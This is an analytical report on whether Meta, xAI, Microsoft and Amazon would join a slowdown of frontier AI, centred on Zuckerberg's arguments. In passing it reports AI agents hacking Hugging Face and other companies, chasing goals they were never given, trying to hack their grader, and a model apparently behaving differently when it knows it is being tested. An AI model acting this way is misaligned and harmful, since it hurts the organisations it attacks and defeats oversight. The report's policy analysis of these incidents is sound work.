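# Where the leaders of Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon stand on pausing frontier AI

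## What is being asked of these four firms, and why does their answer matter?

In 2026 the heads of several companies that build the most capable AI systems began to argue for building them more slowly. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached. Three leading labs set that level in 2026: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon, four other large American developers, are behind them but have the money and computing power to keep training models while a leading lab holds back. The call for slower development can therefore fail if these four refuse, even if the leading labs agree.

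### The firms and the people who run them

Mark Zuckerberg founded and still runs Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta builds the Muse models, the successors to Llama, which it published with open weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and its behaviour depends on them. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and modify the model, and the developer can never withdraw it because other people have copies. Meta is mostly a rival to the leading labs and has no large stake in any of them.

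Elon Musk runs xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Some of the press calls it SpaceXAI. xAI competes with Anthropic. Anthropic is also a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

Satya Nadella is chief executive of Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft also trains its own models, under the name MAI, in its Microsoft AI division. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, heads that division and reports to Nadella, so Nadella decides what the company does when the two disagree.

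Andy Jassy runs Amazon. The company has its own models, called Nova, but it plays a larger part in frontier AI as a big investor in Anthropic and a supplier of the computing power behind Claude. Amazon also sells Claude to its cloud customers. So three of the four firms earn money from a lab they compete with.

### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on his own website. He asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. He had changed his mind since January, when he held that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*).

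One of Amodei's two reasons for the change is the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now do a growing part of the research that produces better systems, which can then do even more of it. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks it has begun across the industry, including at his own company, and that if nobody restrains it, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

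His other reason is the attack of July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei treats it as a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The agents went for targets that nobody had given them and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The attack did little damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. These figures are best read as a well-placed person's guess.

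The remedy has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Anthropic immediately committed to one of them, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. These are independent assessors with lasting access to a company, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. International Business Times reports that Amodei's plan includes desks, badges and company laptops. Puel says Anthropic is the first lab to bind itself to act alone in this way, but calls the commitment modest.

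Amodei thinks the rest depends on the evaluators, because without them nobody could verify a promise to go slower. He compares them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha argues that the comparison is flawed because bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators and keep a narrow power to redact what they write. His objection seems right, and it is a reason not to rely on the evaluators as referees, though they would still see more than outsiders do.

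The next proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may well break antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for this, including a waiver. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is less worried. He promised embedded evaluators on the day the essay appeared and wrote the next day that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported.

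The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Sinha lists four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei considers agreement on a full pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Meanwhile, he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can by refusing to sell AI chips to China and by penalising distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of a better one. He is therefore asking American companies to slow down while staying ahead, and the need to stay ahead limits how far they can slow down.

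Amodei says the pause proposed in a March 2023 open letter made little sense then, because the models of the day could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from them. He calls today's models a gold mine. If slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment, he believes it would greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. The year or two is the delay he hopes slowing down would produce, not the length of a pause.

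### Five requests that go by the same names

The press has used "pause" and "slowdown" to mean at least five different things, and a firm can accept one while refusing another.

Amodei is asking for pacing, which means that training continues and models keep improving, but at a rate that leaves time for safety work. He was blunter in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

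David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development" in The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, and said that regulation was not enough. Anyone who holds this view will see Amodei's plan as a way to continue development.

A firm can also impose a delay on itself. Meta held back its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same, and Anthropic imposed its own delay in November 2026. A firm can do this without anyone else's agreement, and doing it once does not commit it to doing it again.

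In a coordinated slowdown, several developers hold back together, either by agreement or because a law requires it. Amodei, for example, has proposed common limits among companies in democracies.

Finally, a legal limit binds a firm whether or not it agrees. The categories overlap, since a law that caps every developer's pace is also a coordinated slowdown. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei had suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement in September as a subject for global talks. By November he had included speed limits in an outline for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and pacing.

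Such a limit would be hard to police. Amodei's precedent is SALT, the Cold War negotiations that capped American and Soviet missiles. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is the strongest practical reason to want evaluators inside data centres, including the followers'.

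### Two public statements, and who signed them

On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Amodei's essay and a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack by its models, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in the passage that The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes. This is milder than CNN's summary, which described the letter as a plea to the government to slow AI development down. Fortune (2026) also read the letter as a request for the means to slow development in case the world needs to, whereas Amodei's essay asked for the slowdown to begin.

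The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch and more than 1,200 by the next day. The software developer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

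Meta is the only one of the four firms that Axios and The Next Web list among the signatories' employers, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, as did Meta vice presidents, according to CNN. They signed as employees, and their signatures do not commit the company. Zuckerberg, Musk, Nadella, Suleyman and Jassy are not among the prominent signatories. Because the coverage led with the most famous people on the list, this is good evidence, though not proof, that none of the five signed. A few employees of xAI, Microsoft or Amazon may still be among the more than one thousand signatories.

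The *Statement on Superintelligence* is older and calls for much more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. They define superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would be a legal limit on something that does not exist yet. It would leave current models on the market, and the statement contains no test for deciding when a model in training has come too close to superintelligence.

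Over 50,000 people signed within the first weeks, and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, judged them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The total later reached nearly 65,000. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta's staff appear again, but staff from the other three firms do not. The institute's list of notable signatories includes a few AI executives, such as Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, but none of the five leaders. The institute would hardly have left out Zuckerberg or Nadella if either had signed. Musk's absence is the most interesting, because he signed the March 2023 letter.

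### What happens when only the leader slows down

Suppose a leading lab is six months ahead of its fastest follower and pauses for three months while the follower continues at its usual speed. The next level of capability then arrives three months later than it would have, and the lab still leads, but by three months instead of six.

If the lab instead stops for a year, the follower catches up after six months, and its models are the frontier from then on. The pause delays the frontier by six months, and its second half only changes which company leads. Similarly, a lab with a six-month lead that slows to half speed is caught after a year.

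If the leader slows down and its followers don't, the frontier is delayed by at most the leader's head start, however long the slowdown lasts. To get Amodei's extra year or two, the companies that slow down therefore need either a lead of that length over every developer that refuses, or the refusers' agreement to slow down too.

The real race is messier than this sum, and it is not obvious which way the mess cuts. A follower may speed up when a leader stops, because customers, researchers and rented computing power come free. It may also slow down, if it had been learning from the leader's releases. Open weights make a pause leakier, since outsiders can go on improving a published model after its maker has stopped. And recursive self-improvement favours whoever has the best model to do the research with, so a lead may be harder to close than it looks. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally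 Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch them. If he is right, the leading labs could stop for some weeks at little cost, whatever the four firms did. A year would be another matter. (Nor would the consent of the four be enough, if a leading lab or a Chinese developer stayed out.)

People inside the labs who signed the July letter acknowledge that no single lab can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would be better off if all held back than if none did, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others choose.

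Companies behind the leader also have a complaint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei wants to slow the race while running the company that is winning it, and that this company, Anthropic, is preparing to sell shares to the public. Sinha reports a related fear among sceptics that requiring a certificate for models of a given capability would freeze the ranking of companies as it stood when the rule came in. A trailing company that agrees to pace its development may be agreeing to stay behind. The complaint stands even if Amodei's worry is entirely sincere, as Karpf is willing to assume for the sake of argument.

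Whether a follower joins a pause anyway depends on more than its position in the race. Sinha draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure the players are that there is a prize at all. Both players pause at some values and race at others. At values in between, either both would rather pause but each fears being the only one, or the leader pauses while the laggard speeds up to take advantage. Sinha is writing about the United States and China, but the last case describes a domestic follower just as well. In the model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to think that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, and cutting its supply of chips does not have the same effect. Whether these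 four firms would stop therefore depends on what Zuckerberg, Musk, Nadella, Suleyman and Jassy believe about the danger.

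## What does Zuckerberg mean by "personal superintelligence", and will Meta keep its models open?

Zuckerberg worries that a few people might control AI. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that he is "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss. Amodei, by contrast, worries about AI systems that nobody can control. Zuckerberg's remedy for centralization is personal superintelligence, by which he means very capable AI that individuals direct towards their own goals.

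### The letter of July 2025

Zuckerberg introduced the idea in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated 30 July 2025. He writes that over the previous few months Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, and concludes that superintelligence "is now in sight". A few glimpses are thin evidence for that conclusion, and he gives no measurement or forecast to support it.

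Zuckerberg doesn't define superintelligence either, and the AI he describes is much more modest than the AI that the *Statement on Superintelligence* would prohibit. His would know you deeply, help you reach your goals and be a better friend, and see what you see and hear what you hear through a pair of glasses, most of which a very good assistant could do.

He then asks what people will direct superintelligence towards, taking it for granted that somebody will build it. He argues that this new power should go to individuals, as earlier gains from technology did. Two hundred years ago, he writes, 90% of people were farmers, and as technology freed them from the land, they made progress by following their own aspirations. He says unnamed others in the industry instead want to direct superintelligence centrally at automating all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its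 output".

Zuckerberg writes that the rest of the decade "seems likely to be the decisive period" for which of these happens. He does not discuss slowing down in the letter, but this timeline is a reason not to. About four and a half years of the decade remained when he wrote, so a company that believed him and stopped for one year would give up more than a fifth of the time in which it could affect the result.

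### What "The Future is for Everyone" adds

On 28 July 2026, the same day AI employees published their letter on pacing, The Wall Street Journal ran an opinion piece by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. Meta published the full version, an essay of about 6,500 words titled *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. His earlier letter was about who should benefit from superintelligence. In the essay, he also argues that a balance of power is what would make it safe.

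He rejects what he calls the conventional view, that researchers with enough time can align a single superintelligence so well that it is good for everybody. He argues that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence" because people's values conflict, and any single system would have to put some people's values above others'. He thinks people can instead be protected by many systems with different owners, which check one another as firms, voters and institutions do now.

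His thought experiments all compare one person having a superintelligence with everyone having one. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. If only one person had a superintelligent hacker, no computer would be safe, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix security holes.

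Zuckerberg therefore considers an agent aligned if it shares its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, rather than the values of the company that made it. He complains that a leading model refused to help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He has a point, because a few companies do settle such questions for a very large number of people, and no amount of extra research time would make the public agree on the answers.

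The thought experiments are weaker than they look, though, because they assume that equal access gives equal power. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg assumes the opposite when he expects the police and the military to stay ahead of criminals because they will have more computing power and so get more intelligence "from the same models". Meta itself plans a free version for everyone and an auction for extra computing power, so the richer side in a lawsuit would still have the better lawyer. A world in which everyone has some superintelligence may well be fairer than one in which a single company has all of it, but that is a more modest claim than his.

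The same problem is worse for recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg accepts that AI systems may soon improve themselves, and thinks any lab that doesn't give such a system substantial computing power will fall behind. He suggests the system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. He thinks Meta and the other labs should devote enough computing power to self-improvement to stay competitive, and commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to people's own goals.

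Suppose the labs commit 90% of the hardware to people and give 10% to a self-improving system that uses its share 100 times as efficiently. The system can then use about eleven times as much intelligence as all the people together (10 units against 0.9). People's larger share protects them only if the labs pass each efficiency gain on to the public almost immediately.

### Why a pause led by a few labs looks like a harm

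This helps explain why Zuckerberg dislikes delay so much. While a lab holds back a finished model, only that lab has it. He writes that, for the balance of power, the "most dangerous scenario" is that leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however much they justify it "in terms of responsibility and safety". On this view, withholding a model out of caution does the same damage as withholding it to gain power, and it would be even worse if a group of labs agreed among themselves when the public may have the next model.

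But this is an argument against withholding models, so it applies to only some kinds of pause. If the labs stop releasing models but keep training them and using them internally, Zuckerberg's objection is strong. Recursive self-improvement makes it stronger, because the gap between the labs' models and everyone else's would grow every week. If the labs stop training, they have no new models to withhold. People can still use the existing ones, and competitors catch up, so power over AI becomes less concentrated. Someone who feared only concentration should be fairly happy with a training pause by Anthropic and OpenAI.

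To oppose that as well, Zuckerberg needs another premise, and he has one in foreign competition. He thinks that leads in AI last only months, that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable", and that any policy which slows American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. This argument is logically separate from the one about centralisation. A reader could accept everything he writes about the balance of power and still support a pause that included China. (He returned to the question of slowing down in a post in September 2026.)

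He proposes giving the government early access to models instead of delaying their release. The labs would share intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and lend technical staff to help secure critical systems before release. The public would get the finished model with as little delay as possible.

Zuckerberg also makes two concessions that a supporter of pacing could use. He writes that where American labs are more than a few months ahead, "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions", and that if a self-improving system shows any indication of harmful behaviour, the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". He doesn't explain what would count as an indication, or whether adjusting could include stopping. He published this a month after the attack on Hugging Face, which he evidently did not think called for a slowdown.

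### Misuse and loss of control

The obvious objection is that giving everyone a dangerous capability includes giving it to people who will misuse it. Zuckerberg replies separately for hacking and for biological weapons, and his reply on hacking is much stronger. He argues that widely used open-source software has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws, and that companies dealing with incidents like the one at Hugging Face relied on openly available models to patch their systems. This is evidence that defenders gain from wide access, but it doesn't show that they gain more than attackers do, as his argument requires. Still, software can at least be repaired quickly, and one patch can protect millions of machines.

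People can't be patched against biological and chemical attacks the way software can be patched against cyberattacks. Zuckerberg asks for "additional humility" about these risks because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it isn't profitable. He would control the physical materials, speed up the approval of new cures, and change strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Changing strategy later could work for a model on Meta's own servers, where Meta can add a safeguard or switch the model off. It would be much less effective for a model with open weights, because Meta can't take the weights back and the first harmful example might be very large.

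Loss of control is a different problem because it can happen without anyone intending harm. Distributing AI systems among many owners does not by itself make the systems obey them. Zuckerberg expects agents with different goals to keep one another in check. He also argues that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

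This inference is poor. Wide adoption would show that agents behave well in everyday use, where their owners can see what they do, but not how they behave when they are more capable or when nobody is looking. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that outside testers at Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model they had observed. It often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Meta followed up and found initial evidence that this awareness may alter the model's behaviour on a small subset of alignment tests, none of them concerned with hazardous capabilities. Meta did not consider this a reason to withhold the model. That decision may have been right, but if a model can behave differently when it is being tested, its good behaviour with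 a billion users is weak evidence of what it would do in situations they have never put it in.

The idea that agents will check one another has a similar gap. Most people would get their agents from a few companies, so a billion agents might be copies of five or six models, with the same faults. Agents can also cooperate, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. One of Meta's own models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg's essay came out, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

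Zuckerberg finally argues that an AI system that directs its own goals "is not inherently harmful by itself", as long as the overall balance of power favours people. This is not very reassuring, given the calculation with the 90% share.

Jeremy Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, more bluntly calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Meta profits if people believe Zuckerberg, which is a reason to check his argument carefully, but the profit doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

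### From Llama to Muse

Meta can change a personal agent in one of its apps, raise its price or shut it down, but it cannot do any of this to a model whose weights are on other people's computers. Open weights are therefore the only form of Zuckerberg's idea of personal superintelligence that does not require people to trust Meta, and his record on releasing them is a fair test of how committed he is to it.

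Zuckerberg made his main case for open source in a public letter in July 2024, when Meta released a new version of Llama. He wrote that openness would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as quoted in NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*. He added that researchers and regulators can examine an open model more easily than a closed one. He also objected to the fees and rules that Apple imposes on Meta's iPhone apps, and didn't want to depend on another company's closed AI in the same way.

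Zuckerberg's case in 2024 was also commercial. Meta relies on advertising, so he wrote that publishing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue", as it would for a company that sells access to its models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models* contrasts that remark with Meta's moves in June 2025, when it put $14.3 billion into the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Whether or not Zuckerberg intended it, his 2024 reasoning applied only as long as Meta did not sell its models.

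A year later, in his letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

Meta did publish less in April 2026. Its new lab's first model, Muse Spark, was available only on Meta's website and in its app, except that selected users got a private preview of the API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break with the open Llama family. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

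Meta released the first of them, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August along with the essay. It has 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*. Meta designed it to run on a laptop and distilled it from the larger, closed Muse Spark, Fortune (2026) reported. Users can download and alter it but do not get everything that went into making it, The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* notes. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier.

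Zuckerberg accompanied the release with an appeal to Washington. He argues that American labs must obey restrictions on training data that Chinese labs do not face, and that the government should lift them if it wants American open models to lead. He also wants it to refrain from banning foreign open models and to protect distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Amodei wants distillation penalised. Their disagreement matters for a pause because, if the leading lab stopped, distillation would let labs behind it keep learning from the models it had already released.

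Meta kept the promise about Muse Spark on 15 October by publishing Muse Spark Open. It is far larger than Glimmer, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta says it can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported that Wang, now Meta's AI chief, called it the most capable open-weight model from the United States, but that it scored 76.4 on a coding test in Meta's own results, against 85 for Kimi K3, an open Chinese model.

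Three days earlier Meta had released a better model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, described it as the company's most capable model since Zuckerberg rebuilt its AI operation. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the strongest version, Muse Wonder Full, 56 points on its index. Only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Developers pay for Wonder by the amount of text they process, and Wonder Full is available only to subscribers of Meta's coding service. Because Meta now sells access to its best models, the commercial condition of 2024 no longer holds for them.

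### What decides whether Meta opens a model

Meta has named a safety test that an open model must pass. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, because others can modify an open model and run it themselves, and said the model met release criteria drawn from its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". Meta's older *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* shows how such a test can work. Staff record at the outset whether they plan a closed or an open release and judge the risk based on that plan. If a closed model later becomes open, Meta updates its published risk report. When Meta announced in April that Muse Spark was within safe margins "given its deployment context", the model was closed.

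Zuckerberg has also promised that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for both open and closed releases and to review whether each model meets them.

All of this governs which models Meta may open. Nothing that Zuckerberg or Meta has published commits the company to opening a model that passes, and in the August essay he promises only "some open source models". The choice among safe models is Meta's, and its recent conduct suggests that commerce weighs heavily in it. Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for repetitive tasks that Meta launched on 9 November, would seem a natural candidate for publication. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) describes it only as a service that customers pay for, through Meta or a cloud provider. (Meta may still publish it later, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2.)

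Meta will most likely keep opening models that are good but not its best. It released the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after the closed one, and by then it had a stronger model, Wonder, to sell. This partly serves Zuckerberg's stated aim, because people who download Muse Spark Open have a model that Meta cannot take away. But they still depend on Meta for its strongest model, much as they depend on Anthropic for Claude.

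### What a published model does to a pause

If Meta joined a pause and stopped training, anyone with Muse Spark Open and enough hardware could continue from where Meta left off. They could train the model further on their own data, remove its safety training, give it better tools, use its output to train another model, or use it for AI research. Meta could not stop them, and neither could the other parties to the pause, who might not know who was doing this.

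How much this matters depends on how good the published model is. Outsiders lack much of what Meta used to make Muse Spark, and few have the computing power to train a next-generation model from scratch. They would probably bring the open model somewhat closer to the frontier but not advance the frontier. Meta's weights currently help them little, because Kimi K3 is also free to download and is better, at least on that coding test. If Meta stopped releasing open models now, outsiders could still make nearly as much progress during a pause.

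Publishing the weights of Muse Wonder Full, which is within two points of the best model on the Artificial Analysis index, would be different. A pause that covered only training would still let Meta give this frontier model to everyone, including developers who had not joined the pause. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, that might even be the responsible thing to do, because it would stop the pausing labs from keeping the best AI to themselves. An agreement that included Meta would therefore have to limit both training and the release of weights.

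## Why does Zuckerberg reject a coordinated slowdown?

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei called for pacing, Zuckerberg responded in a post on X that didn't name Amodei or Anthropic. He wrote that every lab has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a pace that lets it train its models safely, and that it can take its own steps to do so, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). By this reasoning, a lab that finds a problem should slow down and doesn't need its rivals to do the same.

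Zuckerberg argues that AI labs can regulate themselves, and Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) quotes most of his reasons. He says people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, so any lab that doesn't focus on alignment "will fall behind", and that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He also says labs can bring in independent evaluators, as Meta Superintelligence Labs already does in several areas, though he would like more evaluators, of more kinds. And he says they can devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of to recursive self-improvement. According to Mathur's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (2026), he wrote that Meta had already committed to this and that its rivals could do the same. His other example of self-restraint was Muse, a personal agent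 that Meta had launched a week earlier after delaying it for several months.

He repeated the argument to NBC News later that month. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said, adding that each lab should take whatever time it needs internally (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). So he accepts that labs should sometimes slow down, but he thinks each lab should decide for itself when to do so and sees no need for them to do it together.

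Zuckerberg's position reflects how he sees AI. In October he told the Financial Times that he was much closer to thinking AI "can be engineered with normal guardrails" than to what he called the anthropomorphic vision, in which it just goes off and does its own thing (quoted in NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*). He declined to give a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. If he is right about the technology, it's reasonable to expect customers, courts and testers to do much to keep AI safe, as they do with other products. But the normal guardrails for aeroplanes and medicines include a regulator who can keep the product off the market, and Zuckerberg's list includes nothing like that.

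### What customers can punish

Customers readily notice some failures. If an agent books the wrong flight or passes on a private message, its owner will stop using it, so a lab has to train agents to follow instructions reliably to keep its customers. Some of that work should carry over to more dangerous situations, since an agent that respects limits when it shops may also respect them when it can hack. Labs do hold products back for this sort of reason, and OpenAI didn't need an agreement with anyone to do so in September. It halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

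The people an AI agent harms are often not its customers. Suppose an agent does what its user wants in all but one of every million requests, and in that one breaks into a stranger's computer. Almost every user would call it an excellent product. Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had activated Muse and that about a quarter of those who had set it up used it every day, according to TV-SHENJA's *Zuckerberg zbulon planet e Metës për inteligjencën artificiale*. If 2.5 million people each made one request a day of this hypothetical agent, it would break into two or three strangers' computers a day while almost all its users stayed satisfied.

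Zuckerberg also uses "alignment" to mean alignment with the user. Fraudsters want an agent that follows instructions as much as other users do, so demand gives labs no reason to build agents that refuse to help them.

Zuckerberg's prediction that careless labs will fall behind has had little support so far. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its Muse models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. The Muse app came out a month later and became the most downloaded in the United States on both Apple and Android phones, according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’* (2026). Customers may well have been right not to be put off, because the hack happened in a test that went wrong, not in the app. Still, it is hard to see the penalty that his argument relies on in this episode.

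### What liability can reach

An advantage of liability over a common pace is that nobody has to know in advance how fast is safe. Each lab weighs the damages it might have to pay against the gain from moving quickly, and careful labs pay less. Meta has reason to take the threat of liability seriously, because in August 2026 it agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers.

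But a court can make a lab pay only if someone can show whose model did the damage. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce found that their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic went through 141,000 of its own test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU lists all of these cases. In most of them the developer eventually came forward, so tracing isn't hopeless, but it depends heavily on records that only the developer has.

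The developer must also be able to pay damages. Meta is worth about $1.8 trillion and could survive a claim for the hundreds of billions of dollars of damage that Amodei fears, but a small developer couldn't. Shareholders never lose more than the value of their shares, so even a large company has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond its own worth. After the very worst disasters, there might be no working courts to hear a claim.

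Much of this is an argument for better liability rather than for a slowdown. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. Such a rule would help victims find out whom to sue, so anyone who relies on liability as heavily as Zuckerberg does should want it.

### Who lets the evaluators in

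Zuckerberg and Amodei come closest to agreeing on outside testing, where they differ mostly over access. Zuckerberg would have a lab invite outsiders into the areas where it finds them useful, while Amodei would embed evaluators in the company to check whether it keeps its promises.

Anthropic let researchers from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) review internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports their estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI itself. A tester with access only to a finished model could not have measured this rate, which is the most important fact for anyone trying to set a pace for development.

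Zuckerberg is right to want more diverse evaluators, because if the same few organisations assess every lab, they will miss the same problems at each one. But more evaluators won't help if they are careless. The hack that Meta disclosed in August happened during testing by an outside firm, Irregular, when what Meta called a misconfiguration gave the model access to the internet.

When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, it promised to publish a full report with additional safety evaluations soon, according to *Mark Zuckerberg affirme que Meta a atteint le niveau*. Customers could therefore use Meta's most capable model before outsiders could read the full case for its safety.

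### What it costs to slow down alone

Anthropic has since done roughly what Zuckerberg recommends. On 30 November Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next model (the first and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think a six-week delay would be ruinous. UA.News notes that the company continued smaller-scale research, which would make up some of the lost time.

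Amodei himself calls six weeks "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lab can therefore fix a fault on its own if the repair takes weeks, but if it takes a year, the lab can do so only by falling behind, and a less careful company may then build the next generation of models.

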